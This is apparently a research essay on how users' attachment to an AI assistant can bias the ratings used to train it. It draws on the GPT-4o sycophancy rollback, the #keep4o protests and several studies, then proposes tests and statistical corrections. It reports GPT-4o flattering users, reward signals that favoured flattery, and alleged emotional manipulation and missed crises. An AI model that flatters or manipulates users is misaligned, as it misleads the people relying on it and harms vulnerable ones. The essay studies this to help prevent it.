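In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to its second, longer account, the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked useful when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

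A new reward signal can make a model favor flattery without being very strong. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer two points higher. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total reward, the frank answer still leads by 0.4 points. At 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not give the real weights. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

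Before the release, OpenAI had tried the new version on a small number of users, who liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the technology site The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone judged the new version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to the site, the new version had won the trials because users came back more often.

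The trial was also a poor check on the training, because both relied on users' approval. The essay *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them* compares such trials to a step of reinforcement learning, because the company keeps a change only if users respond well to it. If users like flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the same preference will help the model pass its trial.

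None of this evidence is specific to invested users. OpenAI did not say how long the people in the trial had used ChatGPT, whether they paid for it or how attached they were to it. If OpenAI assigned the versions at random, as companies usually do in such trials, leniency alone couldn't explain the result, and people must have preferred something about the new version. The first-time users in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues also rated sycophantic advice higher.

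OpenAI had seen cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations increased sycophancy, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general. This could make the problem worse for long-term users, because ChatGPT has more of their conversations to remember.

In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and felt that it understood them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the emails as one of the first signs that the chatbot was destabilising some of its users. Counting them as praise would have been misleading. Still, the emails seem ominous partly in hindsight, and many of the delighted users were presumably well.

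After the rollback, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as sycophancy even if trial results were good. It also planned to let some users volunteer to test models before launch. Volunteers are likely to be keener on the product than most people, so the plan could give invested users more influence.

### Replacement, return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and, without warning, removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Many users quickly complained on Reddit. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, some had lost a way of working or suspected that ChatGPT was now sending their questions to cheaper models. Others felt a personal loss. One post with 10,000 upvotes said GPT-4o had helped the writer through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. By Sunday 10 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam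 Altman, had promised to bring the model back. He said it had been a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on for their work.

GPT-4o returned only for paying subscribers. In late September, some of them noticed that ChatGPT was passing emotional or sensitive conversations to another model even when they had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI defended this as a safety measure, and a new petition asked the company to stop, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位.

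In January, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this could still be about 100,000 people. Protesters also disputed the percentage. Free users could not select GPT-4o, and subscribers had to switch back to it whenever ChatGPT moved them to GPT-5. The figure therefore partly reflected how easy the model was to choose.

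The protest continued after the retirement. About thirty people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's headquarters, and by October the largest petition had 23,930 signatures. Signatures are an even weaker measure than daily use, because anyone can sign and people who prefer the newer models have no reason to.

The protesters influenced later models. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's subscribers had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality and the controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Attached users can therefore change how a model behaves by persuading its developers, even if their ratings never enter a reward model. A company that carefully corrected its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would still be open to this influence.

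### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and looked for ten themes, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion or relying on it for productivity.

About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment. Some people had named their assistant and believed it existed only in GPT-4o. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% expressed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, meaning people had built GPT-4o into their work or daily life. A creative professional called the sudden loss a huge blow to business.

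Only part of the 13% is evidence about work. Both researchers agreed that a post mentioned productivity or automation in only 55 cases, or 3.7%. Most of the other posts in this group must have been included because the writer felt more confident, valued or understood, which Lai also counts as instrumental. The data may therefore include few people like the freelance programmer, who has put months into a technical setup.

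Lai also found anger at losing the choice of model. Posts that mentioned this loss were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights, such as "consent" or "user control" (27.7% versus 14.9%). They were only slightly more likely to express grief or betrayal, and that difference could be due to chance. Among posts that described the change as forced or imposed, 51.6% used the language of rights, but there were only 31 such posts. The link may also be partly a result of the method, because Lai identified both kinds of language with word lists, and someone who complains of having "no option" is likely to mention choice or rights.

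If people were angry about losing the choice, their protest is weaker evidence about the quality of GPT-4o's answers. A customer can object when a shop stops selling her usual brand without thinking the brand is faultless.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts on X from 8 and 9 August. Naito classed 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones as mainly about attachment. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others, but it could also reflect who uses X in each language or how they normally write there. Only six of the 150 posts were mainly about how well the models performed.

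Both samples are skewed. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. The hashtag attracted people who wanted GPT-4o back, while those who liked GPT-5 or quietly adapted had little reason to use it. More than 90% of the posts Naito studied also came from X, and Naito found them by searching for terms such as "4o". Naito and GPT-5 classified the posts separately, and Naito settled disagreements. Ambiguous posts went into the more emotional category, which would have raised the share of posts classified as being about attachment.

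Neither study shows what proportion of GPT-4o's users were attached to it. The researchers also didn't know how long the people who posted had used the model or how they had rated its answers, so the posts can't show whether attachment lowered anyone's failure sensitivity.

### Did they overrate GPT-4o?

Critics of the protest can point to serious alleged harms. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users in long conversations. The Decoder reports that The New York Times counted about 50 mental health crises allegedly linked to ChatGPT, including nine hospitalisations and three deaths. These are allegations, and the newspaper's count covers ChatGPT as a whole, but they are a good reason not to treat users' affection for GPT-4o as proof that it was good for them.

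Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the complaint that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. They ran 14 scripted emotional conversations five times each with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and had an AI judge score the responses from 1 to 10:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

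The difference in empathy could easily be due to chance. The most worrying result came from a conversation in which a 17-year-old disclosed a history of self-harm. GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

On this evidence, GPT-4o's admirers overlooked a dangerous weakness and imagined a loss of empathy. But they may have had no way of noticing the weakness, since most had probably never been in a crisis that GPT-4o missed. Claude users who approved of conversations that gave them false beliefs were likewise unable to notice the failure. GPT-4o also did better than GPT-5-mini at avoiding unsafe advice.

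The test is also a weak answer to the complaint about empathy. Keeman's company sells the AI judge, and nobody had yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. GPT-5-mini, which the researchers accessed outside ChatGPT, may differ from the models that people complained about. The conversations lasted ten exchanges, so they could not reproduce months of shared history. The judge did not score humour or creativity, which some users missed more than comfort.

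The protesters' defenders can argue that GPT-4o had real strengths that benchmarks didn't measure. OpenAI partly agreed. It restored the model for people who needed it for creative work and preferred its warmth, then tried to make its successors warmer. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thinks a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills or keep track of their thoughts. Users with these needs might notice a loss that wouldn't show up in mathematics test scores.

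An informal blind test gives this view some support. In August 2025 an anonymous developer built a website that showed people pairs of unlabelled answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-5. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results preferred GPT-5, but many still chose GPT-4o, especially if they used AI for emotional support or creative work. Loyalty to the GPT-4o name can't explain their choice, because they didn't know which model had written each answer.

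The test has weaknesses. People chose whether to post their results, and devoted users may have recognised GPT-4o's style. The developer asked both models for short answers without formatting, which may have removed some of the warmth that fans liked. Even a blind preference for GPT-4o could be a preference for flattery. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6%, so people who missed the old model may have missed its warmth, its tendency to agree with them, or both.

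Some critics treated the protest as evidence against GPT-4o. VentureBeat describes one who believed that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. That could be true of some users, but people would also protest the loss of a good model, so the same argument could be used against any model that people tried to save. A petition from November 2026, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent*, objects to the retirement of ChatGPT's older voice features on grounds of accessibility, professional use and the freedom to choose.

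A user's attachment to GPT-4o is a reason to check her complaint rather than dismiss it, and how much checking it needs depends on what she claims. If she says GPT-4o comforted her or helped her finish a novel, she knows more about that than OpenAI does, though she may not know whether relying on the model was good for her in the long run. If she says GPT-5 writes worse dialogue, other people can test the claim by comparing samples without knowing which model wrote them. If she says GPT-4o was safe, her own good experience is weak evidence, because the people it harmed may have been in very different circumstances. Many users could have accurately described what the model did for them but still been wrong to assume that OpenAI could safely keep offering it to everyone.

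### Harsh critics of the replacement

The protesters were not lenient about AI in general. They called GPT-5 cold, uncreative and unreliable, accused OpenAI of cruelty, and posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions. One wrote that GPT-5 deflected blame and ignored users' emotions. This reaction resembles the sense of betrayal that researchers have found among loyal customers. Attachment therefore redirected these users' criticism to GPT-5 and OpenAI, and may also have softened their criticism of GPT-4o.

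Harshness towards a new model can distort comparisons more than fondness for the old one. Suppose a GPT-5 answer is one point better than a GPT-4o answer, so that most users would prefer it 73% of the time. If attached users can tell which model wrote each answer and give GPT-4o an extra 0.4 points, they will prefer the GPT-5 answer 65% of the time. If they also take 0.8 points off GPT-5 out of resentment, they will prefer it only 45% of the time. These figures are invented, but a company could conclude in this way that its new model was worse when its users were mostly angry about losing the old one.

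Thumbs data would be hard to interpret for the same reason. A subscriber who had selected GPT-4o and realised that another model was answering might press thumbs-down on a good reply to protest against the switch. OpenAI would receive a complaint from an invested user, but training the model to avoid that reply would be a mistake.

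## Detecting the bias in a feedback pipeline

When a GPT-4o subscriber pressed thumbs-down on another model's reply, OpenAI could have learned whether the reply was bad only by checking it. Similarly, to detect commitment bias, a developer has to establish which answers failed and which users are invested before looking at the ratings. It can then compare how different users rate the same failures and track individual users' ratings as their investment grows. No company appears to have published such a test.

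### Measuring investment

Companies already hold records of most forms of investment, but every record misleads in some cases:

| Measure | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Time since signing up | Includes people who rarely came back, and omits everyone who quit |
| Hours or number of tasks | Includes people whose job requires the assistant |
| Saved instructions and connected apps | Includes setups that a colleague built |
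| Payment | Includes subscriptions an employer pays for, and omits devoted free users |
| Referral links | Omits recommendations made in person |
| Attachment scores from conversations | Omits affection that users never put into words |

Time since signing up is the easiest measure of investment to use, but long-standing users may also get better answers. In its March *Economic Index* report, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Claude judged the longer-standing users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and 4 after the researchers also allowed for model, type of use and country. If longer-standing users get better answers, they should give higher ratings even without commitment bias. Anthropic also warns that early adopters may differ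 from later ones, and that its data omit people who signed up a year ago and have since left.

Measures of heavy use can also miss invested users. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) defines "power users" of a medical search tool as the top fifth of users by tasks per active day. A doctor who ran thirty searches on one day and never returned could qualify, while one who ran five a day for a year might not.

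A developer should test these measures separately. If paying makes people stricter and building a setup makes them more lenient, a combined score could show no effect.

### Reading attachment from conversations

Billing records don't show users' affection for an AI, so developers have to infer it from what people write. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do this. The study used 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out role-play. Human annotators marked 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as seeking comfort from the AI or claiming that only it could meet the user's needs. Three open models then searched the conversations for the same behaviours.

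The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 1. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met their standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. The best scores were 0.78 for emotional dependence, 0.93 for deferring to the AI on emotional matters and 0.96 for claims of exclusivity. No setup detected the two rarest behaviours, having no need to talk to others (five examples) and returning compulsively (one example). The perfect score for "feeling less alone" came from only four conversations, so it is weak evidence about other users.

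These scores would probably be lower in a real product. Nguyen and colleagues tested each detector on one real case for every four negative ones, but most of the behaviours are far rarer. Suppose a detector finds 90% of real cases in such a test, and 90% of its detections are correct. It then raises false alarms on 2.5% of the negative examples. Emotional dependence appeared in about 1.4% of users' messages, and at that rate only about a third of the same detector's detections would be correct. That share might be higher in practice, because the researchers deliberately made half the negative examples difficult.

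Overreliance also differs from attachment, which Nguyen and colleagues regard as potentially harmless. One man told Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and it asked his name. He angrily told it to pretend to be human for once. The annotators counted his distress as a sign of overreliance, but it was also a fair complaint about a terrible answer. A developer that measured attachment from this conversation would be using his complaint to assign him to a group. The developer should measure attachment only from conversations before the failure.

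The attachment scale that Sharma and colleagues used for Claude has similar limits because it was designed for single conversations. Their classifiers also make mistakes. The one meant to find people who treated Claude as an authority also flagged people who made Claude call them "Master".

### Finding failures without relying on complaints

The developer has to establish which answers failed without using the ratings. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that any way of judging answers can miss failures or count good answers as failures.

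For code, the developer can run software tests. The developer should also record whether the user saw a test fail before rating the answer, because an error message is much harder to overlook than a wrong claim about daylight-saving time. For factual answers, reviewers can check a random sample against reliable sources. The reviewers shouldn't know how the user rated the answer or how invested she is.

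Later corrections are useful but can make the test circular, because users who excuse a mistake don't report it. If the freelance programmer writes back that her client's reminders went out an hour late, the company learns of the failure because she complained. The company can avoid this problem by confirming the error, searching for other people who received the same wrong claim, and leaving the programmer out of the comparison.

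Clicks and edits are weaker evidence. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes an AI tool for reviewing papers, with a button for marking comments as resolved. Users clicked it on 24% of the comments they had liked and 41% of those they had disliked. The researchers suspect that people also used it to dismiss comments they disagreed with.

The developer also has to look for complaints in more than one place. In tests for *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), some participants who imagined a serious problem, such as a harmful answer, skipped the thumbs buttons and looked for another way to report it. A loyal user who describes a failure in a detailed bug report hasn't hidden it, even if she never presses thumbs-down.

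### Comparing ratings of the same failure

Suppose the developer finds that uninvested users flag 60% of the known failures they rate, and invested users flag 45%. The number of rated failures it needs from each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two flagging rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a gap where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of p₁ − p₂. With rates of 0.60 and 0.45, the result is 7.84 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170. A five-point gap, with rates of 0.60 and 0.55, would require about 1,500.

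The formula assumes that every rating is independent, which is roughly true if each comes from a different person. Ten ratings from one strict user mostly repeat the information that she is strict. To allow for this, the developer multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per user and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same user. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same correction to raters who share working conditions. If ρ is 0.2, each group needs:

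| Ratings per user | Ratings needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 306 | 62 |
| 20 | 816 | 41 |

The ratings should also cover dozens of different failures. If all 170 concerned daylight-saving time, the result might apply only to that mistake.

Finding enough rated failures is harder than the formula suggests, because users rate few responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google and found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns. At that rate, the company would need about 28,000 known failures per group to get 170 rated ones. Other deployed products get ratings on 0.5% to 5% of responses, according to figures cited in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*.

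Typed complaints are more common. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge the tone of developers' follow-up messages, and about 7% were negative. The model's "negative" label matched human judgement in 85% of the cases they checked. If 12% of known failures drew a typed complaint from uninvested users and 9% from invested ones, the developer would need about 1,600 known failures per group, rated or not, to detect the difference. Tone can also mislead, since a correct answer may annoy a user who doesn't understand it.

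Counting only rated failures can also mislead a developer about who reports more problems. Out of 10,000 failures in each group, uninvested users might rate 100 and flag 60, while invested users rate 200 and flag 90. Invested users then flag a smaller share of the failures they rate (45% versus 60%) but a larger share of all failures (0.9% versus 0.6%). A reward model trained on thumbs would learn a weaker penalty from invested users' ratings, but an engineer looking for bugs would learn more from those ratings. The developer should report both shares.

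Detecting the bias also requires ratings of sound answers, to distinguish general leniency from lower sensitivity to failures. Suppose uninvested users flag 60% of failures and 10% of sound answers. If invested users were more lenient overall, by enough to flag only 45% of failures, they would also flag only about 6% of sound answers. If they still flag 10% of sound answers, the difference is specific to failures.

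*EduPanel* (2026) provides an example of such data. Experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. But they often spotted an error without changing their own rating of the video. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's assessment contained a planted error, and 17% where it was correct. This is another reason to ask about errors separately from overall quality. Many customers in a survey described in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) left negative comments about a product they would recommend, like the Tesla owners who reported faults in cars they would buy again.

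### Making the comparison fair

Zhao points out that two people can use the same model and see different failures because they ask it for different things. An invested programmer might ask about obscure libraries, while a newcomer asks for a simple loop. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a model less accurate when it failed at something easy. The newcomer might therefore flag more failures only because hers occur on easier tasks.

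The cleanest comparison is between people who received the same wrong claim. If too few people did, the developer can match failures by task, difficulty and how easy the error was to notice. It should also match users by expertise in the subject, such as years of programming, but not by familiarity with the assistant. Familiarity comes with investment and may be one way investment changes ratings, so matching on it could hide part of the effect.

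Even a well-matched comparison can't show whether investment came before leniency. For that, the developer has to follow the same users over time. In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of rated failures that users flagged:

| | First two months | After some subscribed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who subscribed | 50% | 45% | −5 points |
| Users who did not | 60% | 58% | −2 points |

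By the end, subscribers flag failures 13 percentage points less often than other users, but the gap was already 10 points before anyone paid. Only the remaining 3 points could be an effect of subscribing. Detecting a difference that small would take about 8,500 ratings for each of the four percentages if the ratings were independent. Following the same people over time reduces that number somewhat, because each person's usual strictness cancels out.

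Subscribers may also get a better model, whose failures are subtler, so the developer should compare failures by the same version of the model in the same weeks. Even then, people choose when to subscribe, so the randomised trial described earlier would provide stronger evidence.

Users who leave can also bias the results, because early ratings help predict who stays. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) reports that people who gave a thumbs-up on their first visit to the research assistant Asta were likely to return. Nam and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.15 between the tone of a developer's messages and whether that developer was still using the assistant in the next four weeks. To limit this survivorship bias, the team analyzing the feedback should include everyone who started at the same time, and measure changes in each person's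 ratings using only people who gave ratings in both periods.

### Hiding which model answered

A blind comparison can show how much of a user's preference depends on the assistant's name. The developer shows the user two answers in random order, one from her usual assistant and one from a rival. She sees the names in some comparisons and not in others. If she picks her own assistant 65% of the time with names and 55% without, the names account for 10 percentage points. She may still prefer it without names because its answers are better or suit her taste.

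Other studies already hide the source of an answer from the people judging it. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) had raters rank four pieces of advice without knowing which came from people and which from AI. Hiding the name may be enough in some settings. The study of the data-science tool *MUSE* (2026) didn't tell participants which model they were using, and found no evidence that they could reliably tell a weaker model from a stronger one. But someone who has used one assistant every day for eight months may recognise it more easily. The developer can ask her to guess which answer came from her assistant and check whether her preference depends on guessing correctly.

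Experiments with AI judges give conflicting evidence on how much names matter. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), Claude chose its own answers 47% of the time without labels and 60% of the time with correct labels. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to the same 200 medical questions with and without names. The judges preferred their own answers even without names, and adding names slightly reduced that preference. The researchers think the judges were responding to style. People may behave differently, but if style has the same effect on them, a blind test would not fully remove their loyalty.

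As in the randomised trial, the comparison is most useful when one answer contains a known failure. If a user accepts the flawed answer equally often with and without the name, she may have missed the error or preferred the answer's style.

### Asking again once the outcome is known

A second rating, collected after users learn the outcome, can help separate those who missed a failure from those who forgave it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 200 people shop for products with the help of a chatbot. Participants had requirements, such as 8K resolution for a television, and rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 out of 5 for a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but barely changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on feedback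 given after a simulated outcome.

These people had no history with the chatbot, so the fall in their ratings shows how far ratings can mislead without commitment bias. To look for the bias, a developer could compare how far invested and uninvested users lower their ratings after learning of an error. Suppose both groups first give a wrong answer 4.2 stars, then uninvested users lower their rating to 2.4 and invested users only to 3.4. Both groups probably missed the error at first, but invested users then forgave more of it. If both groups lowered their rating to 2.4, there would be no sign of extra forgiveness.

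A person may also stick to her first rating to appear consistent. To check for this, the developer could ask some users for a rating only after they know the outcome.

How long to wait depends on the task. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), patients rated a health assistant right after using it. Fourteen days later, an in-app notification asked whether they had seen a doctor and how well the visit had matched what the assistant led them to expect. Two weeks would be too short to reveal the daylight-saving error if the programmer asked her question in January. An in-app notification is also likely to miss people who have stopped using the app, so the developer should email them.

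### Auditing the trained model

All these tests examine users' judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose examining the model instead, to see whether its answers show signs of a particular kind of rater's preferences. They theorise that annotators under strain favour answers that validate people's feelings immediately and delay practical advice. They have not yet reported results.

The protocol uses 200 prompts, with 50 in each of four categories: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral questions, and cases on the border between emotional support and a safety refusal. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software measures features such as how early the answer validates the user's feelings, and how much it validates compared with how often it suggests a next step. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strongest on distressing prompts, whereas a model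 that was just trained to be warm should show them on all kinds of prompts.

The planned pilot would apply this to three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, saved after successive training stages, producing 3,000 answers. The researchers would drop any feature that software couldn't measure reliably, for example if the software's labels agreed too little with human ones. Even a clear result wouldn't prove that strained raters were the cause, because the versions also differ in training data and method. The most direct test would check whether raters' preferences shift as they see more distressing material, but only companies and their contractors hold the records it needs.

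A developer could adapt the idea to commitment bias by training two small reward models on its own records, one on invested users' ratings and one on everyone else's, with equal numbers of ratings on matched topics. Both models would score the same pairs of correct and flawed answers. If the model trained on invested users' ratings favored the correct answers by a smaller margin, the difference between the two groups' ratings would have carried over into the reward models. The developer would still need the tests on users to learn whether investment had caused that difference.

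### Privacy and planted errors

Scoring users' attachment means inferring from their private conversations how lonely or devoted they are, then linking that to months of their behaviour. A company could also use the scores to work out which customers would tolerate a price rise. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they could not follow users over time. The paper-reviewing tool stored nothing about its users beyond their feedback, which protects them but prevents anyone from comparing the votes of invested and uninvested users.

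Nguyen and colleagues reduced the privacy risk by using only donated conversations, running the AI models on their own machines and paraphrasing quotations. Asking for consent can skew the sample, though. Of the 303 people in the original survey, 167 agreed to share their chats, and those who refused may have had the most intimate ones. A developer could begin with payment records and the number of saved instructions, which it has to store anyway. If it scores users' attachment, it could keep the scores from its sales staff and delete them after the test.

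Planting errors in a live product would be harder to justify, because the programmer pays for correct answers and a false one could harm her client, who never agreed to take part. Researchers should instead plant errors in a separate study with harmless tasks, where participants consent beforehand and learn the truth afterwards. Telling participants to expect mistakes may make them more careful than usual, so the study could underestimate how many errors they miss at work.

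Using natural failures avoids the deception, but it obliges the company to tell users about the errors it finds. Once it has confirmed that the daylight-saving answer is wrong, it shouldn't wait until spring to see whether the programmer notices. It can save any rating she has already given, send her the correction and ask her to rate the answer again.

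## Reweighting ratings and redesigning feedback

A developer that finds commitment bias in its ratings can reweight them, or change what it asks users and when. Inverse propensity weighting is a standard way to reweight ratings. Survey statisticians use it when some kinds of people are more likely to reply than others. They weight each reply by 1 divided by the person's chance of replying, so a rating from someone with a 1% chance gets a weight of 100, and a rating from someone with a 4% chance gets 25.

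### Correcting for who rates

In the earlier example, 70% of users were uninvested and preferred the correct answer about daylight-saving time 80% of the time. The other 30% were invested and preferred it 40% of the time. Suppose 10,000 users see both answers, and invested users rate four times as often:

| | Users | Ratings | Votes for the correct answer | Weight | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
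| Uninvested | 7,000 | 70 | 56 | 100 | 5,600 |
| Invested | 3,000 | 120 | 48 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 190 | 104 (55%) | | 6,800 (68%) |

Weighting the ratings to correct for who responds restores the 68% that the developer would have seen if everyone had rated. The result is still below the 80% among uninvested users because invested users make up 30% of the weighted vote, and they still prefer the wrong answer.

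The correction also reduces precision. With such unequal weights, the 190 ratings provide about as much information as 129 equally weighted ones. Weighting cannot recover the views of people who had no chance of rating, such as the freelancer who cancelled in his first week.

The method assumes that, within each group, people's opinions don't affect whether they rate. If invested users who liked the wrong answer were twice as likely to rate as those who didn't, the corrected figure would be about 64%, and the error would not be detectable from the ratings. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* tests a statistical model for cases where opinions do affect who rates, using simulated users and treating GPT-4's scores as the truth. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. The model missed by only 4 to 13 points when given rough figures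 for how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them. Without those figures, similar models missed by 22 to 33 points. A developer could get better information by asking a random sample of users for a rating and checking which of them would normally have stayed silent.

Companies that learn from behaviour instead of ratings have a related problem, because a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a user copies an answer only if she likes it and is in a situation where she would copy an answer she liked. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she likes an answer. If she copies only 20% of the answers she likes, there is still a 55% chance that she liked an answer she didn't copy. If she copies 90% of them, the chance is 13%. The method trains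 the reward model on these probabilities instead of counting every uncopied answer as a failure.

The method produced accurate reward models in simulations, but its guarantee holds only if the estimated probabilities are right. Copies alone are enough to estimate only the product of the two chances, not each one. The method also estimates them from the prompt and response, without information about the user, so it would treat a loyal user's fondness for a flawed answer as an ordinary preference.

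### Correcting for how people rate

Rater models try to correct flawed judgements by estimating how each person rates. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) traces the approach to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 estimated a table of error rates for each worker. The calculation can start with the majority's verdict on every item. It then estimates how often each worker disagrees with those verdicts, gives accurate workers more influence, revises the verdicts and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

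This differs from simply discounting lenient people. Suppose 20% of answers contain a failure, and three users flag answers at these invented rates:

| | Flags a sound answer | Flags a flawed answer | Chance of a failure if she flags it | Chance of a failure if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninvested user | 10% | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Invested and lenient | 6% | 45% | 65% | 13% |
| Invested and less sensitive to failures | 10% | 45% | 53% | 13% |

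A lenient user's complaint is the strongest evidence of a failure, because she so rarely complains about a good answer. A developer should trust her silence less, rather than halve the weight of all her feedback, which would discount its best evidence of failures.

Some rater models allow only for leniency. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies a Rasch model to people who label hate speech, and gives each rater a severity but no sensitivity of their own. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates both. The method takes a finished reward model and fits a line for each rater:

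rating = slope × reward score + offset

The offset measures how lenient a person is, and the slope measures how strongly their ratings respond to quality as the reward model measures it. Most people give too few ratings to fit a reliable line, so the method moves each estimate towards the average, and further when the evidence is weaker. If the programmer's few ratings suggest a slope of 0.4, the average slope is 1.0 and her own data get a weight of 25%, her estimated slope is 0.85.

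Raj tested this on 1,394 people who had scored AI responses from 0 to 100. The typical error in predicting a person's scores fell from 25.5 points to 23.3. Part of the improvement remained even after Raj shuffled the reward scores to make them uninformative, so that part came from the offsets. The slopes added a smaller gain. In these data, differences in leniency seem to help predict scores more than differences in sensitivity, though the slopes reflect sensitivity to every aspect of quality and not just failures.

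The method left the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses unchanged at 68.3%. Raj proves that accuracy must stay the same as long as every slope is positive, because moving or stretching one person's scale can't change which response scores higher. It can still affect training by changing the size of the gaps between scores. But if the reward model has already learned to prefer a warm but wrong answer, adjusting each rater's scale afterwards won't reverse that preference.

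Sparse ratings also make it hard to estimate each user's bias. Raj's main analysis required at least six ratings per person. Google's developers rated 0.6% of turns, and at that rate six ratings would take about 1,000 turns. A company would often have to estimate the bias for groups of similar users instead. Those estimates could be inaccurate, since Raj found that age, region, education and other personal traits explained almost none of the differences between raters, though Raj did not test investment.

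### Why a rater model needs known failures

Reweighting ratings to remove commitment bias can strengthen it if the rater model has no outside evidence, because the model can then only compare raters with one another. For example, if three in four raters are invested and approve of a warm but wrong answer, the model may score the answer as good and the fourth rater as unreliable.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators whose choices are inconsistent, for example when the same question is worded differently. This would reduce the influence of careless raters. But someone who forgives the same mistake every time is consistent, so her ratings would keep their full weight.

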